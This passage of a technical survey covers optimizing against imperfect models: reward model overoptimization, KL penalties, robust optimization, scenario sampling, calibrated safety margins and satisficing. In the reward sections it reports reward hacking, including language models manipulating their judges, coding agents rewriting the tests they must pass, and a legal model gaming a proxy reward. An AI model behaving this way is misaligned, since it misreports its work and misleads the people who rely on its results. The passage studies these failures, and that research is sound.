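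*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reduces these swings by temporarily raising the penalty on the safety cost whenever the policy is over the limit. The increase is proportional to the overshoot and inversely proportional to the square of the cost's slope (how strongly a small change in the policy affects the cost), so the correction is gentler where the cost is steep. In three running tasks, the policy took 2 to 4 rounds of training to get back under the limit where the cost was flat, and 5 to 7 where it was steep.

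They compared twelve methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their method finished below the limit on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, its final cost was between 23.4 and 24.4, so a policy would break the limit if its true cost were 2 units higher than estimated.

Gao, Ding and colleagues had measured underestimation in CPO, which finished these four tasks with costs between 25.0 and 33.3. CPO has no gradually adjusted multiplier, so a lagging one can't explain the excess. Underestimation might explain it, but so might the approximations in CPO's updates. Belouadah and colleagues didn't measure the critics' bias, and their results show that exceeding the budget isn't enough to diagnose it.

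### Optimizing a learned reward

Developers of language models often can't write down what makes an answer good, so they ask people which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and optimizing too strongly for its score can make the answers worse, an effect known as *overoptimization*.

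Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and check every answer with the gold model.

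They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method moved from the original model by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new system's answers. Here p is the probability of an answer under the new system, and p₀ is its probability under the original model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is

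log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

If d now stands for the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance beyond which further optimization lowers the gold reward. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

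The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

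### Which kind of Goodhart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton relate their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Independent normal noise in the proxy would slow the rise of the gold reward but never reverse it, so they interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the β term, which makes the gold reward fall, to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy would favour length even when answers become far too long.

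Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these data. If informative answers tend to be long, the proxy may reward length itself. Padding then raises the score without improving the answer. The researchers expected no adversarial Goodhart because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

This division is an interpretation of two fitted constants, since the experiments didn't measure the variants separately. The researchers acknowledge that noise with a different distribution, such as a power law, could also make the gold reward fall.

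One common remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during optimization. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting optimization into k rounds adds βd · log k to the final gold reward. Retraining then reduces the loss from the β term but not the loss that α reflects.

### Newer measurements

The 2022 study found no clear law for the effect of training data size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any number of answers.

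This peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels had no errors, only the larger proxies gave statistical grounds for preferring √(log M) to log M. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

Both candidate laws imply sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The explanation resembles the calculation of the optimizer's curse for many options. If answers have independent, normally distributed rewards, the best of m answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Comparing every pair among m answers takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons can rank about √(2M) answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in this model, the gain can't exceed

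σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the allowed divergence in nats, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They recommend choosing K close to log(pM). Ten times as much data would then justify only 2.3 more nats of optimization.

The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. The proof that such gains are achievable uses a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data, like the adjusted values in Smith and Winkler's remedy. Optimizing that proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward, so the reward would level off instead of falling. Real reward models don't equal this expected value. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model, and the researchers leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

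Training against a poor proxy may fail to improve the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training pushed the model's answers to the maximum permitted length, making the length limit an active constraint.

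### The penalty for drifting

A common safeguard is to penalize the language model for moving away from the original one. Training then maximizes

average proxy reward − w × KL divergence

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the answers similar to those on which the reward model is reliable. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without it, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

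Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the original model. However high the target for average proxy reward, and however small the permitted divergence from the original model, some policy meets both. It does so by behaving like the original model almost all the time and, very rarely, giving an answer with an enormous score.

Suppose the original model's answers score at least t with probability 1/t², a power law. A new policy gives such answers with probability 1/t, which raises the average score by at least about 1. The table compares its divergence with that for a light tail, where the original probability is e^(−t):

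| Score t | Share of such answers | Divergence, power law | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With the power law, the penalty for the increase in the average score almost disappears as the scores become more extreme, whereas with the light tail it stays at nearly 1 nat. At t = 1,000 under the power law, the policy leaves 99.9% of its answers unchanged, so average quality hardly improves unless the remaining 0.1% are extraordinarily good. They won't be if true quality has a light tail and the high scores come from errors.

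The penalty works better if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, weakening the penalty raises the average quality without limit.

They also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. These results suggest but don't prove that the models' errors have light tails. The errors also probably aren't independent of answer quality.

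The theorem shows that bad policies with little divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow during training, which could still improve quality. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the proxy reward is very high, a policy under such a cap can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by giving better answers. Bounding the reward from above would rule out this kind of failure.

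### A stand-in for human judgement

Researchers who study safety budgets and those who study reward models both compare an estimate with a better measurement at the points the optimizer has chosen. In a simulator, they can find the true cost by running the policy, because the simulator defines what counts as a cost. Scores from a gold reward model, however, can still differ from what people want.

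Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their 2022 study. People may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such choices would give the same trick a high score. Reward models also tend to make similar errors, so a gold model can overrate the same answers as the proxy. The 2022 study used the GPT-3 architecture for both models. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama model as the gold standard and Qwen models as proxies, which may reduce the number of shared errors.

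Replacing the learned reward with an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program, removes some of these errors. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check of the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with invented steps. It also describes language models that manipulate the models judging them, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. The 2022 study left out this adversarial behaviour because its models were too weak for it, and warned that its curves might no longer hold for models capable of it.

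## Safety margins, robust constraints and calibration on chosen solutions

Wu and colleagues made their agents safer by adding a margin to every cost estimate, but too large a margin reduced the reward. Engineers and planners face the same trade-off when they keep a solution some distance inside a modelled limit. The distance they need depends on how many solutions the optimizer can choose from.

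### A margin that allows for the choice

In the haulage example, every bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and the engineer's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. Suppose the firm subtracts 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 tonnes, from each estimated limit. The risk of an overload is then 5% on a route fixed in advance. If the firm takes the route with the highest of three estimates, the risk rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten routes, it is 40%.

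To bring the risk back to 5% with k routes, the firm needs a margin that each error stays below with probability 0.95^(1/k):

| Routes | Risk with a 3.3-tonne margin | Margin for a 5% risk | Average load with that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.3 tonnes | 36.7 tonnes |
| 3 | 14% | 4.2 tonnes | 37.5 tonnes |
| 10 | 40% | 5.1 tonnes | 37.9 tonnes |
| 100 | 99% | 6.6 tonnes | 38.4 tonnes |

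The average load rises even though the margin grows. The largest of many errors varies less than a single error does, so the firm can aim closer to 40 tonnes at the same risk. More routes still benefit the firm, as long as the margin accounts for the firm choosing among them.

The firm can do this calculation only if it knows how large the errors are, whether they are independent, and how many options it has. An optimizer that sets continuous quantities has infinitely many options, many with nearly the same error, so counting them doesn't help. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this problem for costs estimated from data. They look for a prediction that is high enough for every possible decision at once, since the optimizer might return any of them. Existing theory provides a simple margin that achieves this, based on the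 complexity of the set of possible cost functions. But the margin can be wider than a particular problem needs, and the complexity can be hard to estimate.

### Constraints that hold for every plausible value

In *robust optimization*, the planner first specifies an *uncertainty set*, which contains every plausible value of the uncertain numbers, and then accepts only solutions that satisfy the constraint for all of those values.

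Take one linear constraint:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

Suppose each true coefficient aⱼ can differ from its measured value āⱼ by up to a fraction ρ. For a given solution, the worst value of aⱼ is the one that makes the term aⱼxⱼ as large as possible, which adds ρ|āⱼxⱼ|. The constraint holds for every value in the set exactly when it holds with all these additions:

(ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ) + ρ(|ā₁x₁| + … + |āₙxₙ|) ≤ b

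The second bracket, multiplied by ρ, is the margin. It can still go into a linear program, because a solver can replace each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and require −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ.

Suppose a tonne of either product at the two-product plant might use up to 2.5% more furnace capacity than the owner thinks. The furnace limit becomes 1.025(x + y) ≤ 4, or x + y ≤ 3.90. The best plan moves from (3, 1) to (3, 0.90), and its value falls from 11 to 10.8.

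If the true coefficients are in the uncertainty set, every solution that satisfies the tightened constraint also satisfies the true one, so the guarantee holds whichever solution the optimizer picks.

The margin also grows with the size of the terms, which discourages solutions that rely on large terms cancelling out. Nemirovski's antenna shows the benefit. A robust design that allows for errors of up to 1% in every weight guarantees a gap of at most 0.0815 between its diagram and the target, compared with the nominal design's planned 0.059. In 100 trials with random errors of that size, the robust design's gap averaged 0.078 and never exceeded 0.081, while the nominal design's averaged 507. The robust antenna sent 72% of its energy into the intended cone, compared with 15% for the nominal one.

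The robust design works because its weights are small. In the straight-up direction, each element's diagram is about 0.16, so errors of 1% can change the total by about 0.0016 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This change can't be larger than the guaranteed gap, so the sum can't exceed about 50. In the nominal design, the sum was more than half a million.

### What robustness costs

In the NETLIB problems that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski studied, protecting against errors of 0.1% worsens the objective value very little, but protecting against larger errors worsens it more. Roos and den Hertog (2018), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, note that when the coefficients can be off by 1%, 27 of the 90 nominal solutions severely violate at least one constraint. Some of the robust solutions for errors of this size are up to 10% worse than the nominal ones, and in extreme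 cases no solution satisfies the constraints for every coefficient value in the uncertainty set.

Roos and den Hertog give two reasons for such high costs. Robust optimization allows no violation, however small, and it protects each constraint against its own worst case even if those worst cases can't happen together. Suppose a planner has to stock ten towns before learning the demand. Nine towns will need 100 tonnes of food and one will need 120, but nobody knows which. The robust plan sends 120 tonnes to every town, or 1,200 in all. A plan that sends 100 tonnes to each would be only 20 tonnes short. The robust plan is wasteful if a truck can bring the missing 20 tonnes the next day, but it may be right if people would go hungry.

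An alternative to standard robust optimization limits the expected total constraint violation under the worst probability distribution consistent with what the planner knows. For some NETLIB problems, the standard robust solution for 1% errors was more than 4% worse than the nominal one. Solutions from the alternative method were 0.1% worse and prevented more than half of the violation.

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, keep the constraints strict but shrink the uncertainty set. They assume that at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients take their worst values at once. With Γ = 0, this gives the nominal problem, and with Γ = n, the fully robust one. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability that a solution breaks the constraint is at most

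e^(−Γ²/(2n))

Suppose an investor splits a dollar between a bank account that pays 5% and 199 independent assets. The assets return between 5% and 35% on average, but even the safest loses slightly in its worst year, and the one with the highest average return loses 30%. If the investor prepares for every asset to have its worst year at once, they will leave the whole dollar in the bank and end up with $1.05. With Γ = 46, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.5%, so the best portfolio is worth at least $1.10 with a probability of at least 99.5%.

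### Protecting one plan or every plan

The investor can rely on the 0.5% because the returns come after the choice and don't depend on it. When coefficients are measured before the choice, an optimizer tends to select solutions that depend on those with favourable measurement errors, so the probability of a violation can exceed the formula's bound.

The difference can be large. Suppose n coefficients have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and write ‖x‖ for √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). For a plan x fixed before the measurements, the total error has a standard deviation of σ‖x‖, so a margin of 1.645σ‖x‖ gives a 5% risk. To be 95% sure that no plan at all breaks the constraint, the planner needs a wider margin, because some plan will line up exactly with the errors:

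| Uncertain coefficients | Margin for a plan fixed in advance | Margin that protects every plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 σ‖x‖ | 2.8 σ‖x‖ |
| 10 | 1.6 σ‖x‖ | 4.3 σ‖x‖ |
| 100 | 1.6 σ‖x‖ | 11.2 σ‖x‖ |

Most problems need a margin between the two. With ten routes, the haulage firm needed 2.6 standard deviations, because it could use only one bridge at a time, not an arbitrary mixture of all ten. The smaller margin can also be enough if the planner has shrunk the measurements using the right prior, because the true values then scatter around the adjusted ones whichever solution the optimizer chooses.

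An uncertainty set can also contain probability distributions. In *distributionally robust optimization*, the planner chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over all distributions close to the observed data. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, compared all the ways of turning data into a decision and a predicted cost. They required that, as the amount of data grows, the probability of the true cost exceeding the prediction must fall at a set exponential rate. Among the methods that meet this requirement, a distributionally robust one gives the lowest predicted cost. The proof assumes the true distribution belongs to a known family with a limited number of parameters.

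Without such a family, the sets can become very large. Liu and colleagues discuss a common type whose radius must shrink no faster than N^(−1/d) for the set to contain the true distribution, where N is the number of observations and d the number of uncertain quantities. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. But the predicted cost can be high enough even if the set doesn't contain the true distribution. Liu and colleagues construct sets that protect every decision under much weaker assumptions and give a bound that is nearly the tightest possible in how fast the risk falls as the data grow.

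### Sampling the constraint

Suppose a bridge's capacity varies from day to day, and a firm has measured it on 19 days. The firm loads tomorrow's truck to the lowest of those 19 values. If tomorrow is like the other days, each of the 20 days is equally likely to have the lowest capacity. The truck therefore has a 5% chance of being too heavy, however the capacities are distributed.

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proved a general version, now known as the *scenario approach*. The planner draws N random samples of the uncertain numbers, requires the solution to satisfy the constraint for each sample, and then optimizes. The problem must be convex, which for the constraints means that any point on the line between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. If the problem has d variables, the probability that the solution breaks the constraint for a new sample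 is, on average, at most

d/(N + 1)

With 10 variables, 199 samples give an average risk of at most 5%. With 1,000 variables, the same bound takes 19,999 samples.

To prove this, we take N + 1 samples and leave out one at a time. The solution for the other N can violate the left-out constraint only if removing that constraint allows a better solution. In a convex problem with d variables, this is true of at most d constraints, just as two lines fix the best corner of a polygon. At most d of the N + 1 constraints are therefore violated when left out. A new sample is statistically equivalent to one left out at random, so its constraint is violated with a probability of at most d/(N + 1).

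This bound already accounts for selection because the proof applies to the optimized solution itself. No matter how closely the optimizer fits its solution to the N sampled constraints, the new sample has no influence on which solution it chooses.

Even when the average risk is 5%, an unlucky set of samples can give a solution with a much higher risk. Calafiore and Campi show that d/(εβ) − 1 samples are enough to keep the risk below ε with probability 1 − β. For two variables, with ε and β both at 1%, that is 19,999 samples. They solved such a problem and found an optimal value of −1.5594, where lower is better. The exact robust solution, which allowed for every possible value, had −1.5590, only 0.0004 worse.

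Calafiore (2016) gives a sharper bound. The probability that the risk exceeds ε is at most the probability of d or fewer failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε:

Σ (from j = 0 to d) C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)^(N−j)

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of N. For the two-variable problem, this reduces the number of samples from 19,999 to fewer than 850.

Both bounds hold only for convex problems. Picking one of several separate routes isn't a convex problem, so the bound for a single variable no longer applies. If the haulage firm has 19 measurements for each of three equally good bridges and picks the one with the highest minimum, the risk is 9% instead of 5%, and with ten bridges it is 14%.

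The samples must also be independent and come from the same conditions the solution will face. Each sample must show which solutions would be acceptable, including untried ones. A bridge's capacity on a given day does this, because it determines which loads are safe that day. The furnace owner's records don't, because a day at 2.5 tonnes shows the temperature only at 2.5 tonnes.

The bounds limit how often a solution fails but not how badly. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which x must almost always be at least zero, but in one case out of a million must be at least a million. Sampling will almost certainly miss the rare case and return x = 0, which falls short by a million when that case occurs. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the size of the worst violation and relates it to the probability of a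 violation.

A planner can test any solution on fresh samples, however it was found. Calafiore and Campi use a standard inequality to show that about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the risk of a violation to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. The test also works for nonconvex problems and requires no further optimization. But if a planner tests many solutions and keeps the one with the fewest violations, that count will tend to be too low, for the same reason that the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

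### Calibrating on the solutions the optimizer returns

In experiments by Thind and colleagues, conformal margins, which are set from a constraint model's errors at random points, covered as few as 17% of the returned solutions. Their remedy, *selected-risk calibration*, sets the margin using the returned solutions instead.

They have in mind a company that trains a constraint model once and then uses it for many tasks with different prices or costs. Checking every solution with a simulator would be too slow, but the company can check a sample of them before it starts using the model. They consider margins of the form

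m(x) = η · [(1 − θ) + θ · σ̂(x)/σ̄]

where σ̂(x) is a second model's estimate of the constraint model's typical error at x, and σ̄ is the median of these estimates. With θ = 0, the margin is the same everywhere. With θ = 1, it is proportional to the estimated error. The size η scales the whole margin.

The procedure compares five safety margins, one for each value of θ. For each θ, it adjusts η until the margin worsens the objective by the same chosen amount on average. It then solves 300 sample tasks with each margin, checks every solution against the true constraint, and keeps the margin with the fewest violations. Because the procedure chose the margin using that count, the count isn't a fair estimate of the risk. The procedure therefore fixes the margin, solves 300 new tasks and counts the violations again.

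Thind and colleagues set a target of at most 12% for the selected risk and certified a margin if at most 19 of the 300 new solutions violated the constraint. A margin with a true risk of 12% would average 36 violations, and its chance of having 19 or fewer would be less than 1 in 800. They tested 40 margins, so the probability of certifying any margin above the target was at most 40/800, or 5%. The proof doesn't require convexity or an accurate constraint model.

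The researchers checked 30 of the 40 margins on another 200 tasks each, using simulations of the methane reactor and the chemical plant. The procedure had certified 22 of these, and none of the 22 broke the true constraint in more than 5% of the new tasks. The 8 rejected margins broke it in 13% to 20%. When the researchers repeated the certification of all 40 margins with new tasks, only one decision changed.

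The test is strict, because 19 violations out of 300 is only 6.3%. A margin with a true risk of 8% would meet the target but pass only about one time in six. A larger sample would reject fewer acceptable margins but require more checks. At one cost level, the procedure already needed 1,800 checks of the true constraint, with 1,500 used to compare the five margins and 300 to certify the winner. If each check took an hour in a detailed simulator, that would be 75 days of computing.

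The certificate covers the average over tasks, not any single solution. Thind and colleagues drew equal numbers of tasks from five families of objectives, so a margin with an overall risk of 5% could still fail in 25% of the tasks from one family if it never failed in the others. The certificate also applies only to the solver that produced the solutions, since another solver might return different ones.

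### Trust regions and other margins at equal cost

Another way to avoid a model's mistakes is to keep the solution within a *trust region*, a set of solutions around the training data. It can be a box, which keeps each variable within its recorded range, or the *convex hull* of the data, which contains only weighted averages of recorded points. Suppose the two-product plant has always made equal amounts of both products, up to 2 tonnes of each. The box allows any mix of up to 2 tonnes of each product, while the convex hull allows only equal amounts. Both rule out the best plan, (3, 1). The model can still be wrong inside a trust region, so a solution within the hull can still break the true constraint.

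Thind and colleagues compared several methods on the reactor, the chemical plant and the water network. They replaced the simple margin with a more flexible correction, fitted to the model's errors at solutions returned by an optimizer and at points near the modelled limit. They adjusted each method to give up the same amount of objective value, and did this for three amounts. The table shows the share of solutions that broke the true constraint at the largest amount, which is what the scaled conformal margin usually gives up. Some averages cover fewer than five runs.

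| Method | Reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned solutions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Scaled conformal margin | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| The same, retrained with the extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Several models combined | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Locally weighted conformal margin | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| Conformal margin plus a constant | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Conformal margin with a higher coverage target | 29% | 20% | 8% |
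| Box trust region | 28% | 26% | 20% |

Across all budgets, the new correction had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. Extra data can't explain the whole advantage, because the retrained conformal margin used the same 2,100 additional points. In the water network, three other methods did slightly better at the largest budget. The researchers suggest that the constraint model was so accurate there that simpler margins could correct most of the remaining error.

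None of the methods was safe on a small budget. At a quarter of the largest budget, solutions with the new correction broke the reactor's constraint 42% of the time, compared with 39% for the box trust region. Even the violation rates of 7% to 10% in the table would usually be too high for certification with a 12% target and 300 tasks.

Thind and colleagues couldn't include the convex hull in the equal-cost comparison because even its lowest-cost setting cost more than the largest budget in every run on the reactor and the chemical plant, in one case 4.8 times as much. They compared 30 settings of the hull with the highest-cost version of their own correction, and the correction led to fewer violations in 24 of the 30 comparisons. The hull led to significantly fewer in three, all in one reactor run where it cost more than twice as much as the correction.

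### When the uncertainty set is wrong

The main objection to margins is that they only move the limit. The optimizer then goes to the edge of the tightened feasible set. At the plant, the robust plan of (3, 0.90) again left no slack in the modelled furnace constraint. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski define robust optimization for data known only to lie in some uncertainty set, but somebody has to choose that set, and it can be wrong in the same way as the original model.

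Being on the edge of the tightened set is harmless if the true numbers lie in the uncertainty set. If they don't, the margin still absorbs part of the error. In the furnace example, the lining cracks open at loads above 3.8 tonnes, and the 4 tonnes allowed by the nominal model made the furnace 32 degrees too hot. If the owner knows nothing about the cracks but allows for a slope up to 10% steeper than measured, the plan uses 3.86 tonnes and the furnace is only 5 degrees too hot. An allowance of 20% would reduce the load to 3.75 tonnes and the cracks would never open, but this would be luck, because the uncertainty set doesn't account for cracks.

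Robust solutions can also be less sensitive to errors than nominal ones, which protects them well outside the uncertainty set. The antenna designed for errors of 1% still worked with errors of up to 10%. Its gap averaged 0.113 and never exceeded 0.216 in 100 trials, and it sent 71% of its energy into the cone. These larger errors were of the same kind that the design allowed for, and other problems, such as a broken element or the wrong wavelength, might do much more damage.

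A more serious problem arises if the margin is also an estimate that varies from one option to another. Suppose the engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 tonnes on every bridge, but for one bridge the engineer reports 0.5 tonnes. With a margin of 1.645 reported standard deviations, the firm subtracts 0.8 tonnes there and 3.3 tonnes elsewhere. A firm that always used that bridge would overload it 34% of the time instead of 5%. An optimizer will tend to pick it because the narrow margin allows a heavier load, so the optimizer now favors bridges whose errors are understated as well as bridges whose capacity is overestimated.

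A margin for errors in the margin would also have to come from a model. Calibration on returned solutions avoids this problem by counting violations of the true constraint, including those caused by understated error bars or missing terms. It depends instead on the sample tasks being like future ones. Thind and colleagues prove that if the distribution of tasks changes, the selected risk can rise by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If a tenth of future tasks come from a source that the sample left out, a certified risk of 12% could rise to as much as 22%. The bound gives little protection against people who choose tasks to get past the margin, as a trader might with a value-at-risk limit.

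## Satisficing and other ways to optimize less

A firm that adds a margin or calibrates its limits still searches hard for the best plan under the corrected model. It could instead leave the model unchanged and search less hard. Trust regions do this by keeping solutions near the data. In Thind and colleagues' tests, a strong enough pull toward a known safe point restored the coverage that the optimizer had lost. An older approach is to stop searching once the firm finds an option that is good enough.

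### The first acceptable option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant and can calculate his best action. Real people have to search for their options and can't compare them all. Simon proposed that they set an *aspiration level* and take the first option that meets it, a strategy he soon called *satisficing*. He was describing how people cope with limited time and computing power, not proposing a protection against errors in a model.

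It can still reduce the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company receives a stream of proposed projects whose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its estimates have independent normal errors of the same size. On average, half of any estimate above zero is then error:

| Rule | Projects examined, on average | Estimate of the chosen project | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate of at least 1 | 4 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
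| First estimate of at least 3 | 59 | 3.51 | 1.75 |
| Highest of 100 estimates | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

With an aspiration level of 1, the company's chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.92 instead of 1.77, but it is also worth only about half as much as the project a maximizer would choose. With a level of 3, the company hardly differs from a maximizer. Satisficing reduces the selected error only because it selects less strongly for high estimates, so a company with this kind of noise would do better to choose the project with the highest estimate and shrink that estimate.

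Satisficing has a clearer advantage when a higher estimate no longer brings a higher value. In the threshold example, where the target falls once the proxy passes 3, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 2 gets an average target value of 2.3, whether it has a hundred options or a million.

A limit on what is safe has the same effect. The haulage firm's bridges can all carry 40 tonnes, and the engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. If a customer wants 38 tonnes moved, the firm can take the first bridge with an estimate of at least 38, load exactly 38, and never overload a bridge. If the customer wants 41 tonnes moved, the firm will reject bridges until it finds one that the engineer has overestimated, and will always overload it. The firm has to satisfice on the load as well as the route. If it takes the first bridge with an estimate of at least 38 but fills the truck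 to the estimated limit, it overloads the bridge 59% of the time.

The outcome also depends on the order in which the satisficer examines its options. Suppose the owner of the two-product plant wants a plan worth at least 10 and has a model that puts the furnace limit at 4.1 tonnes instead of the true 4. Starting from a current plan of (2, 1), the owner raises both products in proportion and stops at (2.5, 1.25), which is worth 10 and puts 3.75 tonnes in the furnace. A solver with the same model and aspiration level uses the simplex method, which checks only the corners of the model's feasible set. It starts at (0, 0), moves to (3, 0), worth 9, and stops at (3, 1.1), which is worth 11.2 but overloads the furnace with 4.1 tonnes.

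### How workers approach a limit

People at work rarely calculate an optimum, but they can still end up at the edge of what is safe. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. Instructions never settle every detail, so workers try out variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. Managers push for lower cost and workers look for ways to save effort, so the variations that persist tend to move the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

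In his account of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, no single decision took the ship over the boundary. A shipyard had added equipment, the trucks were overloaded, there were too many passengers, and managers had moved the ship to another port and put the crew under time pressure. The people responsible worked in different departments, and each was trying to be cost-effective. How much risk each could safely take depended on what the others had already done, which none of them could see.

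Rasmussen says court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl show the same migration. These cases support the mechanism, but they can't show how often it leads to accidents, because courts don't investigate companies that stayed close to the boundary without an accident. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift, but because it was built from his model, it shows that his account is coherent, not that it is true of real companies. The report of a 1989 World Bank workshop describes "high reliability organizations" that have learned to operate efficiently and safely close to the boundary, so pressure toward it doesn't always end in an accident.

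### Small steps and sudden ones

Workers usually reach a limit through many small changes, while a solver can propose a plan on the modelled limit the first time anyone runs it. Rasmussen's account suggests this difference, though he doesn't compare workers with solvers.

Small steps help if they reveal a noticeable change along the way. If the furnace lining cracks open above 3.8 tonnes, operators who raise the load by 0.05 tonnes at a time will see the temperature rise by 10 degrees instead of the usual 2 at the first step past that point, which puts the furnace 2 degrees over its limit. Readings vary by about 10 degrees from day to day, so operators would need to stay at each load for a while to be sure the change was real. The solver's first plan goes straight to 4 tonnes, which would put the furnace 32 degrees over.

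But warning signs may be missing. Rasmussen points out that hazardous systems usually have several independent defences, so breaching one has no immediate, visible effect. If a backup fan removed the extra heat, the furnace operators could pass 3.8 tonnes without noticing, and only the fan would then keep the furnace from overheating. In such systems, he argues, defences tend to degrade over time, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers an accident.

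Workers may leave slack unused for years, whereas a solver leaves none in an active constraint. But when engineers add a margin, workers tend to adapt and use it up. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. A solver given a furnace limit of 3.9 tonnes instead of 4 will keep the 0.1-tonne margin unless someone edits the constraint, though the managers who can edit it are under the same cost pressure as everyone else.

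Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, because operating close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably. He also argued for visible indicators in an earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*. A safety campaign can counter cost pressure, but only while the campaign lasts.

### Edge instantiation

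Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that satisficing would make a very capable AI system safe. He starts from the claim that, for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring plan is an extreme case they would find bizarre or terrible. He calls this problem *edge instantiation*.

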